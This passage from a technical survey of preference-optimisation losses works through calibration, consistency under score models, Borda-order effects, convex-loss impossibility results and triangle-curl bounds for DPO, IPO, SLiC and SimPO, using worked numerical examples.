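The expected loss is lowest at $q = \eta$. Among predictions with the wrong sign, it is lowest at $q = \tfrac12$, so the calibration function is $\tfrac14(2\eta-1)^2$ and the loss passes the test. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the theory of human choice to reach a similar conclusion, that preference optimisation doesn't need a convex loss.

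### The best prediction for each loss

IPO's loss is a rescaled squared loss. With $c = 1/(2\tau)$, it equals $c^2(1-\rho/c)^2$, where $\rho$ is the winner's lead in log-ratio. The earlier results for the squared loss therefore carry over, so the best log-ratio difference is $c(2\eta-1)$ and the calibration function is $c^2(2\eta-1)^2$. Each label sets a target lead of $c$ for its winner. Conflicting labels set opposite targets, so the best difference reaches size $c$ only when the labels are unanimous. Substituting for $c$ gives a best difference of $(\eta - \tfrac12)/\tau$, which is linear in the preference probability $\eta$.

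The earlier results for the hinge loss apply to SLiC, so the best prediction is $1$ or $-1$ and the calibration function is $|2\eta-1|$. If the hinge starts at another margin $\delta > 0$, the loss is $\max(0, \delta - t) = \delta\max(0, 1 - t/\delta)$, which multiplies both the best prediction and the calibration function by $\delta$. The calibration function then shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does, which is consistent with the failure of the hinge that starts at zero.

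For SimPO, setting the derivative of the inner risk to zero gives

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \frac{\sigma(\gamma+t)}{\sigma(\gamma-t)}.$$

The right side increases with $t$ and equals 1 at $t=0$, so the best prediction has the correct sign for every $\gamma$. At $\eta = 0.6$, the best prediction is 0.73 with $\gamma = 1$, compared with 0.41 for the unshifted logistic loss, so the margin widens the lead even on contested pairs. The same margin raises the calibration function at $\eta = 0.6$ from 0.020 to 0.054. A quadratic approximation at zero shows that the calibration function is about $\tfrac12 e^{\gamma}(2\eta-1)^2$ close to a tie. The margin changes the constant but not the exponent, so the guarantee keeps its square-root form.

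The DPO row repeats the earlier results for the logistic loss. The best predictions and calibration values for the exponential and squared hinge losses come from Bartlett and colleagues. In the table, $t$ is the prediction scaled by $\beta$ or $2\tau$, and $\theta = |2\eta-1|$. The calibration value applies for $0 < \varepsilon \le \theta$.

| Loss | $\varphi(t)$ | Best prediction | Calibration value | Estimate of $\eta$ |
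|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-t})$ | $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | $\log 2$ minus the entropy of $\eta$ | $\sigma(t)$ |
| IPO | $(1-t)^2$ | $2\eta-1$ | $\theta^2$ | $(1+t)/2$ |
| SLiC | $\max(0,1-t)$ | $1$ or $-1$ | $\theta$ | none |
| SimPO | $\log(1+e^{\gamma-t})$ | solves $\frac{\sigma(\gamma+t)}{\sigma(\gamma-t)} = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | about $\tfrac12e^\gamma\theta^2$ near a tie | $\frac{\sigma(\gamma+t)}{\sigma(\gamma+t)+\sigma(\gamma-t)}$ |
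| Exponential | $e^{-t}$ | $\tfrac12\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | $\sigma(2t)$ |
| Squared hinge | $\max(0,1-t)^2$ | $2\eta-1$ | $\theta^2$ | $(1+t)/2$ |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^t)^2$ | $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | $\theta^2/4$ | $\sigma(t)$ |

DPO, IPO and SLiC all get the order of a pair right, but their optimal predictions differ widely. When DPO's and SLiC's $\beta$ and IPO's $\tau$ are all 0.1, DPO's optimal log-ratio difference is 0.4 for a pair on which annotators split 51 to 49, and 46 for a pair on which they split 99 to 1. IPO's values are 0.1 and 4.9, and SLiC's is 10 for both pairs. For the 51-to-49 pair, SLiC would multiply the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the other by about 22,000, while IPO would raise them by 11%.

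### Reading off the preference probability

Six of the seven losses let us recover $\eta$ from the best prediction. The general reason is a property called properness, which Zhou and colleagues take from the statistician Leonard Savage. A loss for stated probabilities is proper if stating the true probability minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other probability does. DPO's loss applies the log-loss, which is strictly proper, to the stated probability $\sigma(t)$.

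Up to a factor of 4, IPO and the Savage loss are both the squared error $(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the probability assigned to the label that occurred. IPO converts the prediction $t$ to a probability with $q = (1+t)/2$, while the Savage loss uses $q = \sigma(t)$. This difference alone makes IPO convex and the Savage loss nonconvex. One small defect of IPO's conversion is that $q$ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so a value of 1.4 has to be treated as a probability of 1.

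It is easy to use the wrong formula to convert SimPO's prediction $t$ into the probability that the first response wins. The loss is the negative logarithm of $\sigma(t-\gamma)$, which therefore looks like that probability. But at $t=0$ and $\gamma=1$ it gives each response a 27% chance of beating the other, and the two chances should add up to 100%. Using $\sigma(t)$ is also wrong, because at $\eta=0.6$ and the same $\gamma$ it converts the best prediction, $t=0.73$, to 68% instead of the correct 60% that the formula in the table gives.

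SLiC can't be repaired in this way, because its best prediction is the same whether the preferred response wins 51% or 99% of the time. A developer who wants to discard contested pairs, or to tell users how sure the reward model is, therefore has a reason to avoid the hinge loss even if it orders the responses correctly.

*Cal-DPO* (2024) describes it as a potential advantage of SLiC and IPO that they don't require the Bradley-Terry model and can work with general preference probabilities. On a single pair this is no advantage. The logistic loss recovers the log-odds of any $\eta$ strictly between 0 and 1, and Bradley-Terry plays no part in the calculation. A difference can arise only when the predictions for different pairs have to fit together. (*Cal-DPO* uses the word "calibrated" in yet another sense, for an implicit reward on the right scale.)

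### Contextual preference accuracy

Wills and colleagues apply this theory to DPO by name. Their target is contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons that a predictor gets right, with half credit for ties:

$$P(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,\mathbf{1}\{f>0\} + (1-\eta)\,\mathbf{1}\{f<0\} + \tfrac12\mathbf{1}\{f=0\}\big].$$

This is 1 minus the risk under the pairwise 0-1 loss, so its best possible value is $P^* = \mathbb{E}[\max(\eta,1-\eta)]$.

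The word "contextual" reflects the role of the reference model. For DPO's predictor, $f_\pi(x,y,y') > 0$ means

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y'\mid x)} > \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)},$$

so the measure records how often training has shifted the odds within a pair towards the response that annotators prefer. An untrained policy equals the reference model and has $f_\pi = 0$ everywhere, which gives it an accuracy of exactly 50%, however good the reference model is. At the other extreme, a policy that raised the odds of every preferred response by a tenth of a percent would reach $P^*$, though its outputs would hardly differ from before.

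Wills and colleagues prove that every minimiser of the logistic risk also maximises this accuracy. The converse is false, since the policy with the tiny shifts has a logistic risk close to $\log 2$, the value for an undecided model. The rate is the square-root bound given earlier:

$$P^* - P(f) \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}^*},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the logistic risk and $\mathcal{L}^*$ its minimum. As a guarantee the bound is demanding: to be sure of an accuracy within one percentage point of the best, the excess logistic risk has to be at most 0.00005.

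The constant $\sqrt2$ can't be made smaller. Suppose every pair has $\eta = \tfrac12 + \tfrac\theta2$ for a small $\theta$, and the model scores the less preferred response barely higher. Its accuracy is then $\theta$ below the best possible, and its excess logistic risk is about $\theta^2/2$, so the two sides of the inequality are almost equal.

The earlier bounds for the hinge and squared losses apply to SLiC and IPO, respectively. In IPO's original form, the shortfall in accuracy is at most $2\tau$ times the square root of the excess, so with $\tau = 0.1$ and an excess of 0.25, accuracy is guaranteed to be within 10 percentage points of the best.

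### Where the results come from

None of this mathematics is new to preference learning. Wills and colleagues call their consistency and calibration results standard and cite Bartlett and colleagues and Zhang for them. They claim as their own here the formulation of DPO as a surrogate for contextual preference accuracy. Tang and colleagues cite Bartlett and colleagues together with *Are Loss Functions All the Same?* Nishimori and colleagues also work with classification-calibrated losses.

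Steinwart's article is cited less often. *Mind the Gap* cites it for classical consistency, along with work by Zhang and by Bartlett and colleagues, but uses a different framework, designed for restricted model classes. Few papers, if any, seem to apply Steinwart's calibration functions directly to preference losses.

Other fields use Steinwart's definitions and theorems more directly. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) uses his calibration function to study classifiers that must withstand small, hostile changes to the input. It favours his version because the definition can depend on a user-specified class of functions and isn't tied to one target loss. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) adopts his definition of uniform calibration for the same kind of problem. *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization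 Processes* (2020) uses one of his theorems to bound the risk when a prediction feeds into an optimisation problem.

The omission matters little for the pairwise 0-1 loss, because Steinwart's calibration function and the criterion of Bartlett and colleagues lead to the same numbers. It would matter for a developer with a target that Bartlett's criterion doesn't cover, such as the error in the preference probability or the share of majorities that the model gets wrong. By Steinwart's definition, the logistic loss is calibrated for both of these targets, while the hinge loss is calibrated only for the share of majorities.

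### What the test can decide

The test is useful for rejecting losses. It rules out a hinge that starts at zero, a loss with a kink at zero, and scaling the score for only one label without the matching correction. Someone designing a new objective could make any of these mistakes, and neither more data nor a larger model would fix them.

The single-pair test gives almost no basis for choosing between DPO, IPO, SLiC and SimPO. The smooth losses among them are also hard to tell apart near a tie. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around $\rho = 0$ and find that any smooth convex $\varphi$ with a negative slope there behaves like the squared loss, with $\beta$ multiplied by $\varphi''(0)/|\varphi'(0)|$. For the logistic loss that factor is one half, so while the policy stays near the reference model, DPO with $\beta = 0.2$ is approximately IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ in their notation.

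The losses differ at large margins. Suppose the prediction is 5 and the favoured response wins again. The logistic loss has a slope of $-0.007$, so minimizing it still raises the prediction slightly. The hinge loss has zero slope there, while the squared loss has a slope of 8, so minimizing it moves the prediction back towards 1. These differences do not affect calibration for the 0-1 loss, because 5 and 1 have the same sign.

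The difference can be large for a policy. Tang and colleagues trained small policies on three responses with unanimous preferences, a test case from the original IPO paper. The policy converged to always giving the top response with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, despite the intended penalty for moving away from the reference model. It stayed closer to the reference with the hinge, squared and squared hinge losses. Only the losses in this second group have a finite best prediction at $\eta = 1$. Real preferences are seldom unanimous, and Tang and colleagues expect the first group to work reasonably well on them.

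All these guarantees assume a predictor that can treat each pair separately. Tang and colleagues recommend such a predictor in general, but reward models and DPO give each response a single score. For these methods, Tang and colleagues only conjecture that some of the results still hold when the Bradley-Terry model is roughly right.

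## What changes when every response gets one score

Reward models and DPO compare two responses by subtracting their scores, which ties the predictions for different pairs together. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 3, whatever annotators think of A and C. For any three responses,

$$[s(A)-s(B)] + [s(B)-s(C)] = s(A)-s(C).$$

Steinwart's argument relies on minimising the expected loss at each input separately. A score model can reach all of these minima only if the separately chosen predictions satisfy this equation. Otherwise, minimising the overall risk requires a compromise between pairs, which can put two responses in the wrong order even with unlimited data and a loss that passes the single-pair test.

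### A common minimiser for all pairs

Fix a prompt, and let $w(y,y')$ be the share of comparisons that involve the pair $y,y'$. The surrogate risk of a set of scores is an average of inner risks, so it can't be lower than the average of their minima:

$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}} w(y,y')\,\mathcal{C}_{\eta(y,y')}\big(s(y)-s(y')\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{\{y,y'\}} w(y,y')\,\mathcal{C}^*_{\eta(y,y')}.$$

The right side is the Bayes risk, which an unrestricted pair predictor can reach. Scores can reach it if a single set of scores, which we call a common minimiser, minimises the inner risk on every pair. If a common minimiser exists, the excess risk over the best scores equals the excess risk over all functions, and every bound derived so far holds unchanged for score models.

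If no scores attain the surrogate's Bayes risk, the best ones exceed it by some $g > 0$. The bounds still hold, but the surrogate excess in them is $g$ plus any excess left by imperfect training, so the guarantee is never better than $\Upsilon(g)$.

Whether a common minimiser exists depends on the loss and on the preferences together. Write $t^*(\eta)$ for the best prediction on a single pair. We need

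$$t^*\big(\eta(A,B)\big) + t^*\big(\eta(B,C)\big) = t^*\big(\eta(A,C)\big)$$

for all triples. For the logistic loss $t^*$ is the log-odds, so the condition is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. The exponential and Savage losses need the same condition, because their best predictions are multiples of the log-odds.

For other losses, the best leads under Bradley-Terry preferences generally don't add up, so one score per response can't produce them all. Suppose A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, where the strength is $e^r$ and a response wins in proportion to its strength. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time. The expected squared loss is lowest with leads of 0.20 for A over B, 0.33 for B over C and 0.50 for A over C, which is slightly less than the sum of the first two. For SimPO's loss with $\gamma = 1$, the best leads are 0.73, 1.20 and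 1.78, and the third is again less than the sum. For the hinge loss, the best lead is 1 on every pair, which is impossible for any three responses with a strict order because the lead of the first over the third would have to be 2.

So IPO and SLiC still depend on modelling assumptions, even though they avoid the Bradley-Terry model. When each response gets one score, IPO has a common minimiser only if preference probabilities are linear in score differences, and SLiC practically never has one. A loss without a common minimiser can still rank the responses correctly, as the squared loss and SimPO's loss do in this example if annotators compare all pairs equally often.

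### The hinge loss ties A and B

The hinge loss does fail on the same data. Let $a$ be the lead of A over B and $b$ the lead of B over C. As long as all leads are between $-1$ and $1$, the three inner risks add up to

$$3 - 0.2a - \tfrac13 b - 0.5(a+b) = 3 - 0.7a - 0.83b.$$

Both leads lower the risk, but A's lead over C, which is $a+b$, reaches the kink at 1. Since $b$ lowers the risk more per unit than $a$ does, it pays to spend the whole lead on $b$, which gives $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Going past the kink doesn't help. Raising $a$ gains 0.2 per unit on the pair A–B and loses 0.25 per unit on A–C, because a quarter of the annotators prefer C to A. Trading some of $b$ for $a$ loses 0.13 per unit, and lowering $a$ or raising $b$ on its own loses more. The risk is convex, so this is its only minimum:

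$$s(A) = s(B) = s(C) + 1.$$

A and B get the same score, although 60% of annotators prefer A. Scores that put B slightly above A can have a risk as close to the minimum as we like, so a model trained on this loss may rank either response higher.

This invalidates an argument that would otherwise show that the single-pair test is sufficient for score models. Nishimori and colleagues argue that classification-calibrated losses lead to rank-preserving rewards. In their proof sketch, they assume that the best score difference for each pair has the same sign as it would if that pair were considered separately. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, and the strengths 3, 2 and 1 meet the proof's other assumptions.

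The failure was known from an older ranking problem. In bipartite ranking, items are positive or negative, and the aim is to give positive items higher scores. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, study losses of the form $\varphi(s(x)-s(x'))$ for this purpose. If $x$ is positive with probability $q$ and $x'$ with probability $q'$, and exactly one of them is positive, then it is $x$ with probability

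$$\frac{q(1-q')}{q(1-q') + q'(1-q)} = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{q'}{1-q'}\Big).$$

So bipartite ranking always has Bradley-Terry form, with the log-odds of being positive as the reward.

Gao and Zhou prove that the hinge loss and the absolute loss $|1-t|$ are both inconsistent with the AUC, though both are calibrated on every pair. Their hinge example also has three items. If the items have probabilities of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.7, which satisfy the example's conditions, minimizing the hinge loss gives the two lower items the same score. Calibration on single pairs is therefore necessary but not sufficient for consistency with the AUC.

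Their positive result covers most of the other losses. If $\varphi$ is convex, differentiable and nonincreasing, with a negative slope at zero, then the AUC approaches its maximum as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses meet these conditions, as does SimPO's shifted logistic loss.

It is easy to see why if we write the problem in terms of winners and losers. Suppose the winner of each comparison comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the loser, independently, from $p_-$. At the minimum, the upward and downward pulls on the score of each response $y$ cancel:

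$$p_+(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_-}\big[-\varphi'(s(y)-s(z))\big] = p_-(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_+}\big[-\varphi'(s(z)-s(y))\big].$$

Because $\varphi$ is convex, raising $s(y)$ can only lower the expectation on the left and raise the one on the right. A response with a larger ratio $p_+(y)/p_-(y)$ therefore needs a higher score to balance. With the hinge loss, $\varphi'$ jumps from $-1$ to 0 at the kink, so a range of ratios can balance at the same score.

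Gao and Zhou round off the hinge loss's kink by replacing the loss between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ with a piece of a parabola, which removes the tie between A and B. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1 and equally frequent pairs, A's best score is then $1.47\epsilon$ above B's for small $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, A leads B by 0.15 and C by 1.09. The order is correct, but A's lead over B comes only from the smoothing and does not measure how strongly annotators prefer A.

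The common minimiser also matters for rates. Gao and Zhou bound the shortfall in AUC by the square root of the excess risk for the exponential loss, and by twice the square root for the logistic loss. Both proofs use the fact that these losses have a common minimiser in bipartite ranking. For the hinge loss, they obtain a linear bound only when each item is always positive or always negative. The hinge loss then has a common minimiser too, because scores of 1 for positive items and 0 for negative items give every relevant pair a lead of exactly 1.

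Some preference data have the same structure. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if the winner and the loser are independent given the prompt, the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

Conversely, for any Bradley-Terry preferences there is a data source of this kind with the same preference probabilities, though it may compare some pairs more often than the original source. A developer satisfies the condition by design if they pair the outputs of a good generator with those of a bad one and label the good generator's outputs as winners. If the winner is an edited version of the loser, the two are far from independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong.

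The theorem for the AUC doesn't cover the squared loss, which rises again once the lead exceeds 1. But on data with independent winners and losers, minimizing the squared loss also ranks responses correctly. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows that the best score is an increasing linear function of $p_+/(p_+ + p_-)$, the probability that a response is the winner when it appears in a comparison.

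### Pairs that annotators rarely compare

Independence restricts which pairs can be common. Without it, even smooth losses can fail on Bradley-Terry preferences.

Suppose four responses have true rewards of 2.1 for A, 2 for B, 1 for D and 0 for C, and nearly all comparisons are A–C, B–D and D–C. These three pairs form a chain without a loop, so scores can give each of them its own best lead. For the squared loss the best lead is $2\eta - 1$, which under the Bradley-Terry model is $\tanh(d/2)$ for a reward difference of $d$. Relative to C, this gives

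$$s(A) = \tanh(1.05) = 0.78, \qquad s(B) = 2\tanh(0.5) = 0.92.$$

B scores higher than A because $\tanh$ levels off, so one large step adds less to the score than two small steps of nearly the same total size. If annotators compare each of the other three pairs a twentieth as often as each pair in the chain, B still scores higher, by 0.89 to 0.80.

The model orders all three common pairs correctly and errs only on A–B, which annotators rarely see. Its excess error rate is therefore tiny. Steinwart's guarantee is of little use here because it applies to the average over comparisons, while a policy trained on the scores has to choose among all the responses, including ones that no annotator compared with each other.

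The mistake can be much larger than in this example. Suppose one response has a true reward of 5 and is compared directly with C, while another has a true reward of 2.5 and is linked to C by a chain of five comparisons, each spanning a reward difference of 0.5. The squared loss gives the better response a score of 0.99 and the worse one 1.22, although annotators would prefer the better one 92% of the time.

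The squared hinge loss has the same minimisers as the squared loss here, so it makes the same mistakes. With $\gamma = 1$, SimPO's loss gives A and B scores of 2.99 and 3.30. Both losses meet the criterion for consistency with the AUC, so consistency depends on how the pairs arise as well as on the loss. The logistic loss recovers the rewards 2.1, 2, 1 and 0 exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it does so for any pair frequencies, provided the comparisons link all the responses.

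With a finite sample, the choice of pairs matters for the logistic loss too. Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity measure that is low if two score functions can nearly agree on every training pair and still disagree on the test responses. They trained linear reward models on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets, and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following data set.

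| Training data | Connectivity ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Average lead | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two data sets with low connectivity did worst, and both are mostly about safety, unlike the test set. But the comparison covers only four data sets, which also differ in subject, style and label quality, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to connectivity.

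### Preferences that no scores reproduce

So far the preferences have followed the Bradley-Terry model. Now suppose that A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The majority ranks A first, B second and C third, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 would order every pair correctly. But the expected logistic loss on a pair is lowest when the difference in scores equals the log-odds. The log-odds are 0.41 for A over B and 2.20 for B over C, so matching both would put A about 2.6 above C, while the log-odds of A over C are only 0.41. No set of scores can therefore minimize the loss on all three pairs.

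If all pairs are equally frequent, setting the derivative of the logistic risk to zero gives one equation per response:

$$\sum_{y'\neq y} \sigma\big(s(y)-s(y')\big) = \sum_{y'\neq y} \eta(y,y').$$

The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts when $y$ meets each of the other responses once, and the right side is the number it gets on average. These are 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C. The solution is

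$$s(A) \approx 1.03, \qquad s(B) \approx 1.17, \qquad s(C) = 0.$$

The model scores B above A, although the majority prefers A. It gives A a 46% chance of beating B, but the true probability is 60%. Its pairwise accuracy is 63%, while a different set of scores would reach 70%.

The equations also show how the logistic loss orders the responses. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, a response with a higher score has a larger left side in its equation, and so a larger right side. The scores therefore follow the Borda order, which ranks responses by their average probability of winning against the others. These averages are 0.6 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.25 for C, and B comes first because it beats C so heavily. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with observing that reward modelling follows this order.

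The same holds whenever both responses are drawn independently from one distribution $\mu$ and the win probability is averaged over $\mu$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a higher true reward is more likely to beat any given opponent, so the Borda order matches the order of the true rewards. When the model doesn't hold, the two orders can differ, as they do for A and B.

IPO follows the Borda order too. With independent draws from $\mu$, the squared loss has its minimum where

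$$\rho(y,y') = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}[\eta(y,z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}[\eta(y',z)]\Big),$$

which is the form in which Azar and colleagues give the optimum in the original IPO paper. So DPO and IPO agree on the order here, if every response can have any score. They share a property that makes this work: $\varphi(t) - \varphi(-t)$ is a linear function of $t$ for both losses, so only the total number of wins enters the equations. SimPO's loss lacks this property.

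The next table lists the best scores of A and B, relative to C, for four losses. In every column A should come first.

| Loss | Strengths 3, 2 and 1 | Chain of common pairs | 60%, 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1.10, 0.69 | 2.10, 2.00 | 1.03, 1.17 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.51, 0.32 | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.47, 0.53 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| SimPO, $\gamma=1$ | 1.84, 1.15 | 2.99, 3.30 | 1.70, 1.85 |

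Whether the last column shows a failure depends on the target. Putting B first is a mistake under the pairwise 0-1 loss, but it is the right choice if the target is the chance of beating a random response from $\mu$. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to maximise this average win rate, subject to a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Voting theorists have argued for two centuries about whether a candidate who beats every other one head to head should win, and a developer can't settle that question by choosing a loss function.

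When the true preferences don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, the result of logistic training also depends on how often each pair is compared. Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the scores with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true preferences over the pairs in the data. It therefore fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. In the example, suppose annotators compare A and B $w$ times as often as each of the other pairs. If A and B had equal scores at the minimum, the equation for A would require $\sigma(s(A)-s(C)) = 0.6 + 0.1w$, and the equation for B would require $\sigma(s(B)-s(C)) = 0.9 - 0.1w$. With equal scores, both can hold only at $w = 1.5$. For the same annotator preferences, A ranks first when $w$ is above 1.5 and B ranks first when it is below.

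Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea of a best fit in a simulation with sixteen items. They distorted a set of Bradley-Terry preferences without changing the best-fitting scores, then trained on each version. With 131,072 comparisons, both sets of learned scores were close to the same target, but the average error in the preference probabilities was 0.028 on the undistorted data and 0.066 on the distorted data. More data had reduced both errors, but a score model can't remove the part of the second error caused by the distortion.

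Such preferences can arise when annotators disagree. Gölz and colleagues suppose that each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. A user with utility function $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(y')))$, where utilities lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ here measures how sharply users distinguish between responses. A mixture of such users generally doesn't follow any single Bradley-Terry model.

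They then ask how much average utility a method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility it achieves. If no penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, reward modelling leads to the Borda winner, whose distortion is at most of order $\beta^2$ and, for large $\beta$, at least about $\beta$. With a penalty, distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$. In their example, one of three responses is so common in the data that the scores of the other two mostly reflect how each does against it. The reference model almost never produces the common response, so the policy has to choose between the other two, and their scores are in the wrong order.

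Some of the loss is due to the comparisons themselves. Take $\beta = 5$, and let about 20% of users have utility 1 for response A and 0 for all others, while the remaining 80% have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for every other response. A then wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other response. The pooled preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with equal scores for all. Yet A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others only 0.08. Gölz and colleagues use users of this kind to prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

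$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. A loss with a common minimiser recovers the pooled preferences, and these may say little about how much each response is worth to people.

The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard samples new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues prove that for some ways of choosing the pairs, no function of $\beta$ bounds how much worse the top-ranked model can be than another model on the list.

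### No convex loss works for all preferences

No other convex loss finds the majority order whenever there is one, as work on ranking for search engines shows. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012) treats the whole list of scores for a query as one prediction. Steinwart's criterion then applies again, because the lists for different queries are independent of each other. The target is the sum of the penalties for every pair that the scores put in the wrong order.

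Duchi and colleagues show that finding the list of scores that minimises the target loss is NP-hard in this setting, even when all the preference probabilities are known. Majority preferences can form many overlapping cycles, and finding the order that violates the fewest and weakest of these preferences requires a search. A consistent surrogate that was easy to minimise would solve this problem efficiently, so none exists unless P = NP.

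That leaves open whether convex losses work when the best order is easy to find. Duchi and colleagues define a low-noise condition in terms of net votes. If A beats B and B beats C, the net votes for A over C must be at least the sum of those for A over B and B over C. Majorities that satisfy this condition can't form cycles. They prove that even under this condition, no convex $\varphi$ of the score difference is consistent for all such preferences. The same is true if the margin is shifted by an amount that depends on the strength of the preference. Their earlier paper, *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, had already shown that many common surrogates fail in low-noise settings.

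The logistic loss, for example, can rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose A beats B by 55 votes to 45, B beats C by 90 to 10, and A beats C by 250 to 150. The net votes are 10, 80 and 100, so the low-noise condition holds and the right order is A, B, C. But the logistic loss gives A a score of 0.68, B a score of 1.09 and C a score of 0, which puts B above A. A has a large net majority over C, but it wins only 62.5% of their 400 votes. The logistic loss depends mainly on that percentage, so A's score stays close to C's.

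Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012), in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, go further and prove that no surrogate that is convex in the scores is calibrated for pairwise disagreement, or for average precision and expected reciprocal rank, two measures of search quality. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) strengthens such results for certain ranking losses and also shows that convex calibrated surrogates exist for them if the model may output more numbers. For example, a pair predictor outputs one number for each pair of responses. It can recover all the preference probabilities, but turning them into an order is a separate step.

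The positive results for the logistic loss still hold because they assume Bradley-Terry preferences, whereas these theorems show that no convex loss works for every possible set of preferences. A guarantee for a score model therefore needs either some assumption about the preferences or a different target. Duchi and colleagues change the target by first combining many partial judgements about a query into a relevance score for each item or a full ranking, and then training on the result. They show that some convex losses are then consistent for a standard measure of search quality that rewards putting relevant items near the top. In the preference setting, a simple version would be to estimate each response's win rate and train on that, which again gives the Borda order.

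### Measuring the misfit with triangle-curl

For the logistic loss, the size of the problem depends on how far the preference log-odds are from being score differences. Wills and colleagues measure this by going around a triangle of responses. With $f^*$ for the log-odds, they define

$$\mathrm{curl}(y_1,y_2,y_3) = f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1).$$

The sum is always zero for score differences, because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Conversely, if the curl is zero for every triangle, we can fix any response $y_0$ and define $s(y) = f^*(y,y_0)$, and the triangle $y, y', y_0$ gives $f^*(y,y') = s(y) - s(y')$. The Bradley-Terry model therefore holds exactly when the curl is zero for every triangle. In the example with 60%, 60% and 90%, the curl is $0.41 + 2.20 - 0.41 = 2.20$.

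The triangle-curl $\mathcal{I}$ is the average of the squared curl over prompts and three independent draws of a response. Wills and colleagues assume that the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution and that the log-odds have a finite mean square, which excludes unanimous preferences. If the scores can be any square-integrable function, they show that

$$\inf_s \mathcal{L}(s) - \mathcal{L}^* \;\le\; \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I},$$

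where $\mathcal{L}$ is the logistic risk and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is its minimum over all pair predictors. If, in addition, all the true and predicted preference probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the left side is at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$.

The proof first finds the score function closest to the log-odds in mean square. This is $s^*(y) = \mathbb{E}_z[f^*(y,z)]$, the average log-odds of $y$ against a random opponent, and its mean squared error is exactly $\mathcal{I}/3$. In the example, $s^*$ spreads the curl evenly, so it misses the log-odds of each pair by $2.20/3 = 0.73$. The proof then converts this error into risk. The second derivative of the inner logistic risk is $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, which is at most $\tfrac14$, so an error of $u$ in the log-odds raises the risk by at most $u^2/8$. Averaging over pairs gives the upper bound, $\tfrac18 \cdot \mathcal{I}/3 = \mathcal{I}/24$.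 For the lower bound, the second derivative is at least $\delta^2$, so the same error raises the risk by at least $\delta^2u^2/2$.

We can check how tight these bounds are in the example. If all three responses are equally likely, three draws are all different with probability $\tfrac29$, and otherwise the curl is zero. So $\mathcal{I}$ is $\tfrac29 \times 2.20^2 \approx 1.07$, and the upper bound is 0.045. With $\delta = 0.1$ the lower bound is 0.0018. The actual excess of the best scores is 0.032, close to the upper bound. More data or a larger network cannot remove this excess, because the scores were already free to take any value.

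For a logistic excess of 0.045, the square-root bound allows a loss of up to 30 percentage points of pairwise accuracy. The best scores actually lose 4.4 points, all on the pair A–B.
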